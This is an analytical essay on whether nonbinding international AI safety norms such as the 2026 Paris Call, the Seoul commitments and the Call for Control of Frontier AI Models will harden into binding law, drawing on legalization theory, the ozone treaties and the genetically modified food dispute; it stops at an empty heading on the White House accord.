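# How nonbinding international AI safety norms become binding obligations

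## Binding and nonbinding norms, and the AI safety norms now in place

On 9 November 2026 governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted in Paris. The Call is a declaration about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of the text, lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The companies commit to disclose their models' known risks, support outside testing and build ways of shutting models down. All the signatories commit to reporting and early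 warning. No court can order a signatory to keep these commitments, and no regulator can fine it for breaching the Call.

The list of signatories has changed, and the wording differs slightly between versions, whereas states cannot normally alter a treaty so informally. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The tenth company, Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch list. The Canadian version also names four civil society signatories, among them LawZero, the research organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and says the statement is open to new endorsements. The Dutch text and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the matters that need quick results, but the Canadian text does not.

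Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussion. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks enforcement power, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

Like the Paris Call, most international AI safety norms have no legal force. Some scholars of international law and regulation expect such norms to grow into law, and others expect them to take its place. Scholars also disagree about who brings different countries' rules together and whether safety requirements end up stricter or weaker.

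### The lawyer's test

Soft law usually means norms that states or companies accept without taking on a legal duty. Hard law consists of legally binding rules, usually precise ones that some authority interprets or enforces. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen extend soft law to insurance requirements, laboratory procedures and the ethical conditions that researchers must meet before they can publish. This broader definition suits a paper about everything that might steer AI without a treaty. It works less well for asking when a norm becomes law, because an insurer's requirement already binds the customer by contract.

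For international lawyers, an agreement is either binding or not, depending on whether the parties intended to create legal obligations. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains how lawyers determine that intent. Sometimes the parties declare it. The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty. A 1992 text on forests has the words "Non-Legally Binding" in its title. If the parties don't declare their intent, lawyers look at the context, the negotiating history, the form of the document and the nature of the commitments. They presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

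The Paris Call is almost certainly not binding, although that presumption makes it a slightly harder case than it looks. The text contains no disclaimer of legal force, and the signatories "commit" to things in almost every paragraph. But it also has no clause on ratification, entry into force, withdrawal or disputes, and the Dutch government files it as a diplomatic statement. Companies signed it alongside heads of government, and companies cannot make treaties. The wording is also loose, and Abbott and colleagues note that the US State Department often reads vague undertakings, with no criteria for performance, as a sign that the parties did not mean to bind themselves.

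Suppose Canada believed that Finland had withheld a report of a serious AI incident. Under a treaty, Canada could claim a breach, demand reparation and, within limits, take countermeasures, and Finland would have to defend itself under the treaty's text and exceptions. Under the Paris Call, Canada can only protest and apply political pressure. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, describes companies as being in much the same position, since compliance depends on reputation, public scrutiny and internal governance, and a firm may ignore a guideline when commercial pressure is strong. It is less certain how much the legal distinction changes behaviour. Abbott and colleagues leave the question open for agreements without a strong court or agency behind them, but point out that states choose their words with great care, which suggests that states think the distinction does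 affect behaviour.

### Three scales in place of one test

The yes-or-no test puts a treaty with its own court in the same category as one that only states good intentions. Abbott and colleagues therefore measure legal character on three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and possibly make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

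Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use three letters to show a rule's levels of obligation, precision and delegation. A capital stands for a high level, a lower-case letter for a moderate one and a dash for a low one, which need not mean none. The hardest law is [O,P,D], such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, started as [O,P,–] because it was binding and detailed but gave little authority to anyone outside the parties. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, is [O,–,D] because its ban on restraint of trade is vague and the courts have spent more than a century working out what it covers. The forest text of 1992 is [–,P,–].

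A forum where governments consult each other rates only a dash for delegation. A body that gathers information, monitors conduct or offers nonbinding arbitration rates a d. A capital D requires a strong power to judge or an independent power to administer.

The Paris Call as a whole comes out at [–,–,–], but its clauses are not all alike.

| What the clause covers | Who promises | Code | Reason |
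|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for testing models and managing their risks | All | [–,–,–] | No content, deadline or drafting body |
| Publishing evaluation findings in a standard format, in a shared repository | All | [–,p,–] | A definite act, but signatories decide which findings are too sensitive |
| Complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | All | [–,–,d] | National authorities supply both the content and the oversight |
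| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | [–,–,–] | They only "recognize the need" for clarity |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | [–,p,–] | Clear subject matter, no stated form or timing |
| Supporting tests by independent evaluators | Developers | [–,–,–] | Several qualifications |
| Mechanisms to shut down models within the developer's control | Developers | [–,p,–] | Names the mechanism and extends it to training and internal use |
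| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | [–,–,–] | They "acknowledge the risk" |
| Internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | [–,–,–] | A commitment to work on it |
| Sharing information about serious incidents | All | [–,–,–] | They "recognize the value" of better arrangements |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | [–,p,–] | Names the channel, the users and the protection |

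Some of these codes are judgement calls, especially the one for publishing findings. No reasonable coding would change the obligation column, but the other two columns vary. Incident reporting, one of the Call's three headline commitments, is among its softest parts. Under a heading about being committed to early warning, the signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The promise on shutdown mechanisms is firmer, because an outsider with access to a company could check whether it has one.

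The clause on testing shows how drafters soften a commitment. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows no outside testing could argue that it is keeping the commitment. Treaty drafters do the same. Abbott and colleagues cite the UN climate convention, which requires states to act to limit emissions, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. Putting the Paris clause into a treaty unchanged would raise it on the first scale but still require little of developers.

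The promise to comply with standards from national authorities, which looks like the strictest in the document, makes a difference only where an authority has endorsed a standard without requiring anyone to follow it. If a country has already made the standard mandatory, the promise adds nothing to the law, and if no authority has set or recognised one, there is nothing to comply with. This may still prove the most important clause, because a government can give it content by writing a standard, without going back to the other signatories.

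### How a nonbinding norm gains binding force

Hardening is the process by which a nonbinding norm gains binding force, and there are at least six routes.

States can make a norm binding by writing it into a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of aspirations. The later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights imposed legal obligations, spelled out ideas that the Declaration had only sketched, and set up modest institutions to oversee them. Wallach and colleagues use the Declaration to show that soft law lets states try out a commitment before they formalise it.

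A legislature can copy a nonbinding norm into a statute. Pasqua traces the rules on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. The resemblance is good evidence of influence, but it does not establish that the legislators would have written different rules without the guidelines.

A law can also refer to an outside standard and require people to follow it, which is called incorporation by reference. US workplace rules, for instance, require protective helmets to meet consensus standards published by the American National Standards Institute, a private body. A safe harbour is a less strict version, in which anyone who follows a given standard counts as complying with the law. EU law, for example, presumes that toys made to the official European standards meet the safety requirements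 those standards cover. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

The fourth route is a licence or a contract. Abbott and colleagues explain that the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples become legally binding when a loan agreement includes them. Governments have similar power when a company needs their permission. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. According to the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, the government had reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for developers of frontier models by early August, but declined to publish it. Developers who remember the export controls may well treat the framework's terms as binding conditions.

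A court can use a nonbinding norm to decide how careful a defendant should have been, which lawyers call the standard of care. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider voluntary hospital accreditation standards in a negligence case brought after a patient with a broken leg was treated poorly and lost the leg. No statute required the hospital to follow the standards, but they helped show what a responsible hospital would have done.

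The last of the six routes is custom, the practice that states follow because they accept it as law. In *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980), a US federal appeals court held that torture by officials violates customary international law, citing the Universal Declaration as part of its evidence. The Declaration's norms thus became binding through both treaty and custom. Custom is also the most disputed route. Supporters of a declaration tend to argue that it records existing custom or expresses an instant consensus, and other states deny this, so the legal effect of a nonbinding text can stay unsettled for years.

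The legal test for whether a text is binding depends on what its signatories intended, but a legislature, a licensing office or a judge in a negligence case can give a text force even if its signatories meant it to have none. A company that signs the Paris Call has good reason to think it has accepted no international obligation, but less reason to think that nobody will ever quote the Call against it.

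### Binding force, convergence and level

Discussions of hardening often conflate three questions. The first is whether a norm becomes binding. The second is whether different countries' rules converge, or become more alike, however strict they are. The third is whether a rule's level, or how much it demands of those it covers, rises or falls.

Abbott and colleagues distinguish whether a norm is binding from how much it demands. A nonbinding conference declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. A precise rule also does not always demand more than a vague one. In an example they take from the legal philosopher Fred Schauer, drivers who would normally travel at 50 miles per hour take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. A "drive slowly" sign brings them down to 40, while a limit of 55 changes nothing.

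The first ozone treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, made a general duty to protect the ozone layer binding, but it neither made national rules more uniform nor raised the level of protection they required. On the three scales it is therefore [O,–,–]. The United States had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs, the main chemicals at issue, in 1978, while many other countries had no such ban, and the convention let both groups carry on as before. Its main commitments were general and partly exhortation. An assessment of legal status alone would have counted the convention as a success, even though it did not require any country to cut production. The Montreal Protocol introduced required cuts two years later, but developing countries could delay theirs by ten years, so the level rose well before the rules became uniform.

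### The main voluntary norms on AI

The oldest widely used text is the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which date from 2019 and were updated in 2024. Pasqua reports that more than 40 countries have endorsed them, and that an OECD database lists over 900 national policies and initiatives aligned with them in more than 80 countries. Alignment is a loose standard, and many of these policies would probably have favoured transparency and accountability without them. In autumn 2023, the United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, and the G7 published its Hiroshima code for AI developers. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies made commitments themselves.

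Two more texts appeared in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, though *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the Trump administration's term for AI, is a one-page pact. The president called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

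The signatories overlap only partly. Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, and the United States and China joined the Bletchley Declaration, but none of the four is a signatory of the Paris Call.

| Norm | Date | Who agreed | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, updated May 2024 | More than 40 governments | Respect for human rights, transparency, robustness and safety, accountability |
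| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Shared understanding of frontier AI risks and cooperation on policy |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to follow | Testing before and after release, public reporting of limits, sharing of incident information, security |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 later | A published safety framework (a plan for finding and limiting severe risks), with thresholds beyond which the company will not develop or deploy a model |
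| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries at first, and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release, common standards, work towards an international institution |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight |
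| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation methods, disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting |

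## The view that voluntary norms are a first step towards law

People who think texts like the Paris Call will grow into law usually expect this to happen in stages. Governments first agree on something vague or nonbinding. Over some years they learn how serious the problem is and how far they can trust each other, and then they accept duties they would have refused at the start. *Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) gives the theory behind this sequence. It argues that states sometimes move straight to close cooperation, but more often proceed through intermediate steps, such as nonbinding declarations, vague commitments and agreements among a few countries.

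*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes the theory's three routes. States can sign a framework convention, which is a treaty that sets general principles and institutions, then add precise duties in later agreements, usually protocols. A few states can make an agreement and let others join over time. Or states can issue a nonbinding text and make its commitments binding later. Only the last route is hardening in the strict sense, since a framework convention binds its parties as soon as it enters into force.

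### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the difficulty of agreeing on binding duties. Governments bargain long and hard over such duties because breaching them will have harmful consequences, and many governments then need legislative approval. A nonbinding text avoids much of this difficulty, especially when governments know little. Abbott and Snidal say that governments may be unsure about the problem itself, about what other countries want and can do, and about the political reaction at home and abroad. A government in that position cannot tell whether a detailed duty will be easy to meet or ruinous, so it refuses or insists on wide exceptions. A softer agreement lets it promise only what it is ready for and add to the promise later.

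Proposals for AI treaties show how large the uncertainty can be. Most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A government bound to the lowest limit could have had to police hundreds of harmless models, while one bound to the highest could have missed the dangerous ones.

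A nonbinding agreement leads to law only if governments learn from it. Shaffer and Pollack describe work by the legal scholar David Trubek and his coauthors, who argue that nonbinding instruments generate knowledge and build trust through benchmarking, peer review and the exchange of good practice. The British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, have jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though no treaty required them to. Officials who work together in this way learn which tests are informative and how their counterparts handle awkward results.

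They also need common terms, because a duty to report "serious incidents" means little if each country counts different events. In January 2025 the British government published the International AI Safety Report, with contributions from 33 countries, partly to give policymakers a common account of the risks. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, want the United Nations to go further and assemble a reference baseline for safety from existing voluntary texts, including the OECD principles, the G7 Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, on which countries could build their own rules. They led the safety discussions at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that drew 170 countries. A post from the Institute for Law & AI also predicts that existing soft law will affect the design of any later binding regime.

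The last premise is that domestic groups such as companies, campaigners and individual agencies can help write a voluntary norm and then cite it against their own government, even though they cannot make treaties. In 1976, for example, Soviet dissidents set up a group in Moscow to monitor their government's compliance with the nonbinding Helsinki Final Act. A firm that already pays to test its products also has a commercial motive for wanting the norm made binding, because a law would make its competitors pay for testing too.

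If all this holds, governments will accept more binding commitments as their uncertainty falls and support at home grows. Abbott and Snidal do not claim that this always happens, because in their view states often prefer soft law for its own sake. Shaffer and Pollack add the condition that states must not disagree much about how benefits and burdens are divided. Where powerful states disagree, each may promote new norms, binding or not, to undermine the ones it dislikes, as the United States and the European Union did over genetically modified food.

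### The ozone treaties

The standard example is the protection of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in aerosols and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted a nonbinding plan of research through the UN Environment Programme in 1977 and began to negotiate a treaty in 1982, but they could not agree on controls. A group including the United States, Canada, Finland and Norway wanted other countries to restrict CFCs in aerosols. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and its manufacturers had plenty of unused capacity. In March 1985 the negotiators settled for the general duties of the Vienna Convention and asked the UN agency to keep working towards a protocol, if possible by 1987.

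Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments held workshops on the science and economics of controls in 1986, and that September the main American industry group backed international limits. Its members already faced restrictions at home that many foreign competitors did not. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. The parties agreed in 1990 to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries.

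Much of this fits the theory. Governments that could not agree on controls in 1985 still agreed to keep meeting. Their officials had two more years to study the problem, and an industry already subject to national rules came to support international ones. The protocol also lets its parties tighten it quickly. If they cannot reach consensus, they can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds every party without new ratifications.

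The example gives weaker support for the step that matters most for AI, from declaration to treaty. The Vienna Convention was binding from the start, and the 1987 agreement made the obligations more precise. The closest thing to a nonbinding first stage was the 1977 plan, a research programme. Governments have signed many declarations on AI but few treaties. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first binding international treaty on the subject.

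### Governments and scholars who hold this view for AI

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway led in September 2026, is a nonbinding text that asks for binding measures. In the version that Finland's president published, the signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and give countries in every region access to expertise. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capabilities.

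The wording is less firm than some of the press coverage suggests. The signatories address the testing demand to companies and do not say who would make the tests mandatory. They ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. Press summaries that mention binding oversight describe what the signatories seem to want eventually.

Most of the 20 countries are European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The rest include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent, and notes that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris Call seven weeks later, but its promise on outside testing is heavily qualified. More of the larger powers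 joined when the commitments were weaker, a common trade-off in widening an agreement.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closest to asking for the ozone model. He told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan thought it too late to halt development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He argued instead for shared safeguards: rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an institution to set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does for telecoms. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a common legal framework at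 the same session, but neither government put forward a draft.

Lawyers and researchers have done more of the drafting. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed in light of recent warnings from technology executives. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, is known for the theory that states come to obey international norms by absorbing them into domestic law, which is close to the last premise above.

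Villalobos and Maas (2024) argue for a framework convention in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They fear that separate treaties on separate AI problems would fragment international law. A convention could set firm duties where governments already agree and the science is settled, and vague ones elsewhere. To keep the vague duties from staying vague, they would list the planned protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating each, and offer benefits such as market access to states that join. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes a convention and nine possible protocols. Protocols on the most urgent issues would accompany the convention.

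Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a "conditional" AI safety treaty, which would put precise duties in the first agreement. Developers could train a model using more than a set amount of computation only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and internal governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, this would be close to [O,P,D], since the network could act independently of the governments concerned. The treaty would still depend on earlier voluntary work, because most of the institutes were set up without the power to make rules.

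Some supporters of binding rules do not want a general treaty. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) proposes separate regimes for distinct problems, starting with autonomous weapons, and argues that a narrower subject makes agreement easier. By contrast, China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, argues for basing such a body on a treaty.

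### Whether the voluntary stage causes anything

Norms that become law after a voluntary period may be the ones that states already meant to follow. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) gives the best version of this objection. Other scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper responds with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where cuts have removed three-quarters of the rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

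States tend to choose treaties they can comply with. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Many arms control agreements look shallow by that measure. SALT II, the second strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, which roughly matched what both sides already planned.

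They were writing about compliance, but their argument also applies to hardening. If states write into law only the norms they find easy, the voluntary stage sorts easy norms from difficult ones and changes nothing. They also apply the argument to the Montreal Protocol itself, citing an empirical study that found it codified emission cuts that polluters "were voluntarily prepared to accomplish" and pointing out that most of the cuts came before ratification.

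The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments had been negotiating for years before they ratified the protocol, and a manufacturer that expects a legal limit has good reason to start cutting before the limit applies. In 1985 the European Community also rejected the kind of controls it agreed to in 1987, and by 1992 it had accepted a complete phase-out. On the voluntary-first view, governments changed their position partly because of what they learned by negotiating. But the Antarctic findings and the prospect of substitutes for CFCs also explain much of the change, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the Vienna Convention. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that governments reacted faster to the Antarctic findings because they already had delegates, a mandate and a target date.

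Making a norm binding can also matter when its adopters already follow it. A new government or chief executive can drop a voluntary practice far more easily than a legal duty, and the law applies to competitors who never adopted the practice. So even if selection made the voluntary stage less of a cause, hardening the norm into law would still be useful.

The rest of their argument is harder to answer, because it concerns rules that become demanding. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side can punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen. The history of trade and European integration fits this pattern, as states accepted stronger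 enforcement when they took on deeper commitments. States that expect an AI norm to become demanding would have to add enforcement as it does.

How much enforcement AI safety norms need depends on the kind of problem they address. Balakrishnan compared shared AI rules to traffic lights, which drivers everywhere understand in the same way. Drivers mostly want to know what the others will do, so few gain by breaking a shared rule, and a voluntary norm of this kind could become binding with little resistance. But he also mentioned superpower rivalry and huge financial incentives, and in a race each developer may gain by skipping a test that the others perform. Definitions of an incident or formats for reporting test results resemble the traffic case, while limits on releasing or training a model are much more like the race.

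The Call for Control cannot show whether voluntary norms cause binding ones, because few of its signatories host a leading AI developer and mandatory testing would be a small burden for most of them. Better evidence would be a state or company that first resisted a binding duty, then took part in the voluntary stage, and later accepted the duty even though it was a real burden.

### Whether there is time

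Voluntary norms have often been slow to become binding. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and the covenant on civil and political rights in 1966, and the covenant took effect in 1976. Voluntary procedures for trade in hazardous chemicals date from the 1980s, and the Rotterdam Convention, which made them binding, took effect in 2004. The Montreal Protocol on ozone came two years after the Vienna Convention but thirteen years after the first scientific warning. If an AI safety treaty followed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration as slowly as the covenant followed the Universal Declaration, governments would adopt it in 2041.

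AI developers will not wait that long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) notes that the computation used to train leading models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, and cites a forecast that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds by 2027 or 2028.

The speed of change also undermines the premise about learning. CFC molecules did not change between 1974 and 1987, so what governments learned about them stayed true. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability, so a computation limit that covers the dangerous models one year may miss them the next. Scholefield and colleagues report one recommendation to revise such limits every couple of months. If governments spend years agreeing on a definition, it may no longer cover the models they were worried about.

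Some people conclude that governments should skip voluntary norms and go straight to a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, has published an illustrative treaty for that purpose, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It covers many mechanisms that MIRI expects would be divided among several treaties in practice. Going straight to a treaty would save years of voluntary work, but governments would have to settle every open question while negotiating binding duties.

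The usual reply is to put the lasting duties in the treaty and set the numbers through a faster procedure, as the Montreal Protocol did with its two-thirds vote. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the computation limit. They point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without putting a new law through the full parliamentary process. The timetables that Villalobos and Maas suggest and the early protocols in the Cass-Beggs proposal would also save time, by starting work on the detailed duties before the general treaty is finished.

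These devices make a treaty quicker to revise, but governments must first agree to be bound and to let a panel or a majority vote change their duties afterwards. The countries that made most of the world's CFCs took part in the 1985 Vienna negotiations, but they needed two more years and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole to agree on binding limits. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are, did not sign the Call for Control, even though it was nonbinding and asked UN members only to explore the idea of a new institution.

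## The view that voluntary norms stand in for law

Many people expect AI safety norms to stay voluntary, but they disagree about whether that would be a failure. Critics think governments and companies use soft law to delay or weaken binding rules. Defenders think flexible norms suit a technology that changes every few months better than statutes do. Because both camps predict the same thing, a norm that stays voluntary for years is no evidence for either. They disagree about whether a better law would have existed without the voluntary norm.

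### Soft law as a way to undermine hard law

Most earlier scholars treated soft law as either an alternative to hard law or a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack argue that it can also work against hard law, because states and other actors that dislike a binding rule may promote a nonbinding one to undermine it.

On this view, voluntary norms are likely to stand in for law when states, especially powerful ones, are in conflict over who gains from a rule, and when international bodies overlap, so that a state that loses in one can press its case in another. A state that is sure of its interests and has enough allies will try to write new binding law, while a state without that support settles for soft law.

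Their main case is the dispute over genetically modified food. From the mid-1990s American farmers planted modified crops on a large scale, while the European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. The existing hard law, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, favoured the Americans. It requires governments to base food safety restrictions on a scientific risk assessment, and WTO panels enforce it. The EU preferred the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict a product before the science is settled. It had little hope of rewriting the WTO agreement, which would have needed American consent. It therefore promoted precaution in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that writes voluntary food standards, and in negotiations for the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms that the United States never joined.

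The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a WTO case against the EU in 2003. The panel ruled against it in 2006, mostly because the EU had delayed approvals without good reason and several member states had banned crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified food was safe or whether the EU's approval system was lawful. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that trade judges may use their leeway to avoid a clash with neighbouring norms, usually without admitting it. This is plausible but hard to prove. The panel declined to treat the Cartagena Protocol as binding on the dispute, so any influence has to be inferred from how cautious the ruling was.

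Binding law can change the soft law it relies on. WTO law presumes that a national measure is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard, so a voluntary standard can help a country win a trade case. Once this was so, delegates began to bargain as if they were writing law. In 1995 the Codex commission, which normally worked by consensus, approved standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. Voluntary forums are meant to help governments learn from each other, which is harder when every sentence may end up in litigation. The same could happen to AI testing standards if national laws start to give safe harbour to companies that follow them.

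Shaffer and Pollack describe states using soft law against existing hard law, but there is little international hard law on AI to undermine. Critics of voluntary AI norms worry instead about their effect on laws that have not been passed yet. Still, both conditions seem to hold for AI. Strict rules would cost the few countries with leading developers the most, while much of the protection would go to people elsewhere. Governments can also choose between the OECD, the G7, the UN, the Council of Europe and a series of summits.

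### Why states might sensibly prefer soft law

Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer offer a more favourable account in *International Soft Law* (2010). They give four reasons why states choose nonbinding rules, none of which requires bad faith.

The simplest reason voluntary norms can stand in for law is coordination. When states want to do whatever the others do, as in Balakrishnan's traffic light example, they need only an agreed text, and a penalty adds nothing.

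States may also prefer nonbinding norms because they are uncertain about the future, an explanation Guzman and Meyer call delegation. (Abbott and Snidal use the same word for giving power to a third party.) If states suspect that a rule will later prove wrong, they may want a leading state or small group to be able to abandon it and set a new expectation without a formal renegotiation. This is close to the usual argument about fast-moving technology. Defenders less often mention the drawback that leading states can loosen a rule as easily as they can improve it.

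They also describe an "international common law", made up of interpretations of binding rules by courts and other institutions. A tribunal's reasoning usually binds only the parties to the case, but other states adjust to it. AI safety has no tribunal, so this matters little here for now.

Guzman and Meyer's most original reason is loss avoidance. When a court orders one company to pay another damages, the money changes hands without any being lost. Sanctions between states usually cause a net loss. A country that retaliates with trade barriers hurts its own consumers as well as the violator, and a violator's lost reputation does not compensate the victim. Sanctions can still do good by deterring violations, but they destroy value when a violation happens anyway.

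An example with invented numbers shows how this can favour soft law. Suppose two countries promise to let each other's experts test powerful models before release. Over the life of the agreement, there are 20 occasions when one of them is tempted to skip the test. Each time a country skips, the other country loses 20. On five occasions the temptation is small and the country that skips gains 5, for a joint loss of 15. On the other fifteen the temptation is large, perhaps because a rival is about to release a model, and the country that skips gains 12, for a joint loss of 8.

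If the promise has no legal force and nobody punishes violations, the countries skip all 20 tests. Their joint loss is (5 × 15) + (15 × 8) = 195.

Now suppose that the promise is binding and that a violation leads to retaliation, from which the violator loses 10 and the retaliating country gains only 2, a net loss of 8. The threat stops the five small violations, each worth only 5 to the violator. It does not stop the fifteen large ones, because each is worth 12, more than the violator loses from retaliation. The pair still loses 8 from each large violation and now loses another 8 from the sanction, for a total of 15 × 16, or 240. The binding agreement prevents a quarter of the violations but leaves the two countries 45 worse off.

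| Temptations | Joint loss without a sanction | Joint loss with a sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 small, 15 large | 195 | 240 |
| 10 small, 10 large | 230 | 160 |

With these numbers, the sanction is worth having if at least seven of the 20 temptations are small. A penalty of more than 12 would deter every violation in the example, so nobody would have to impose it. Countries rarely have such a penalty available. They do not know exactly what a violation is worth to the other side, some violations are mistakes, and severe retaliation also does serious harm to the country that carries it out.

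The argument has two limits that matter for AI. It counts only the losses of the countries that made the agreement, so if a dangerous model could harm people in a third country, the two parties may choose a weaker agreement than everyone affected would want. It also depends on sanctions that destroy value, as sanctions between states do, whereas a fine on a company goes to the treasury. Loss avoidance may therefore help explain why the Paris Call is nonbinding, but it does much less to explain why a government would choose a voluntary pact with companies in its own territory.

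### The White House accord

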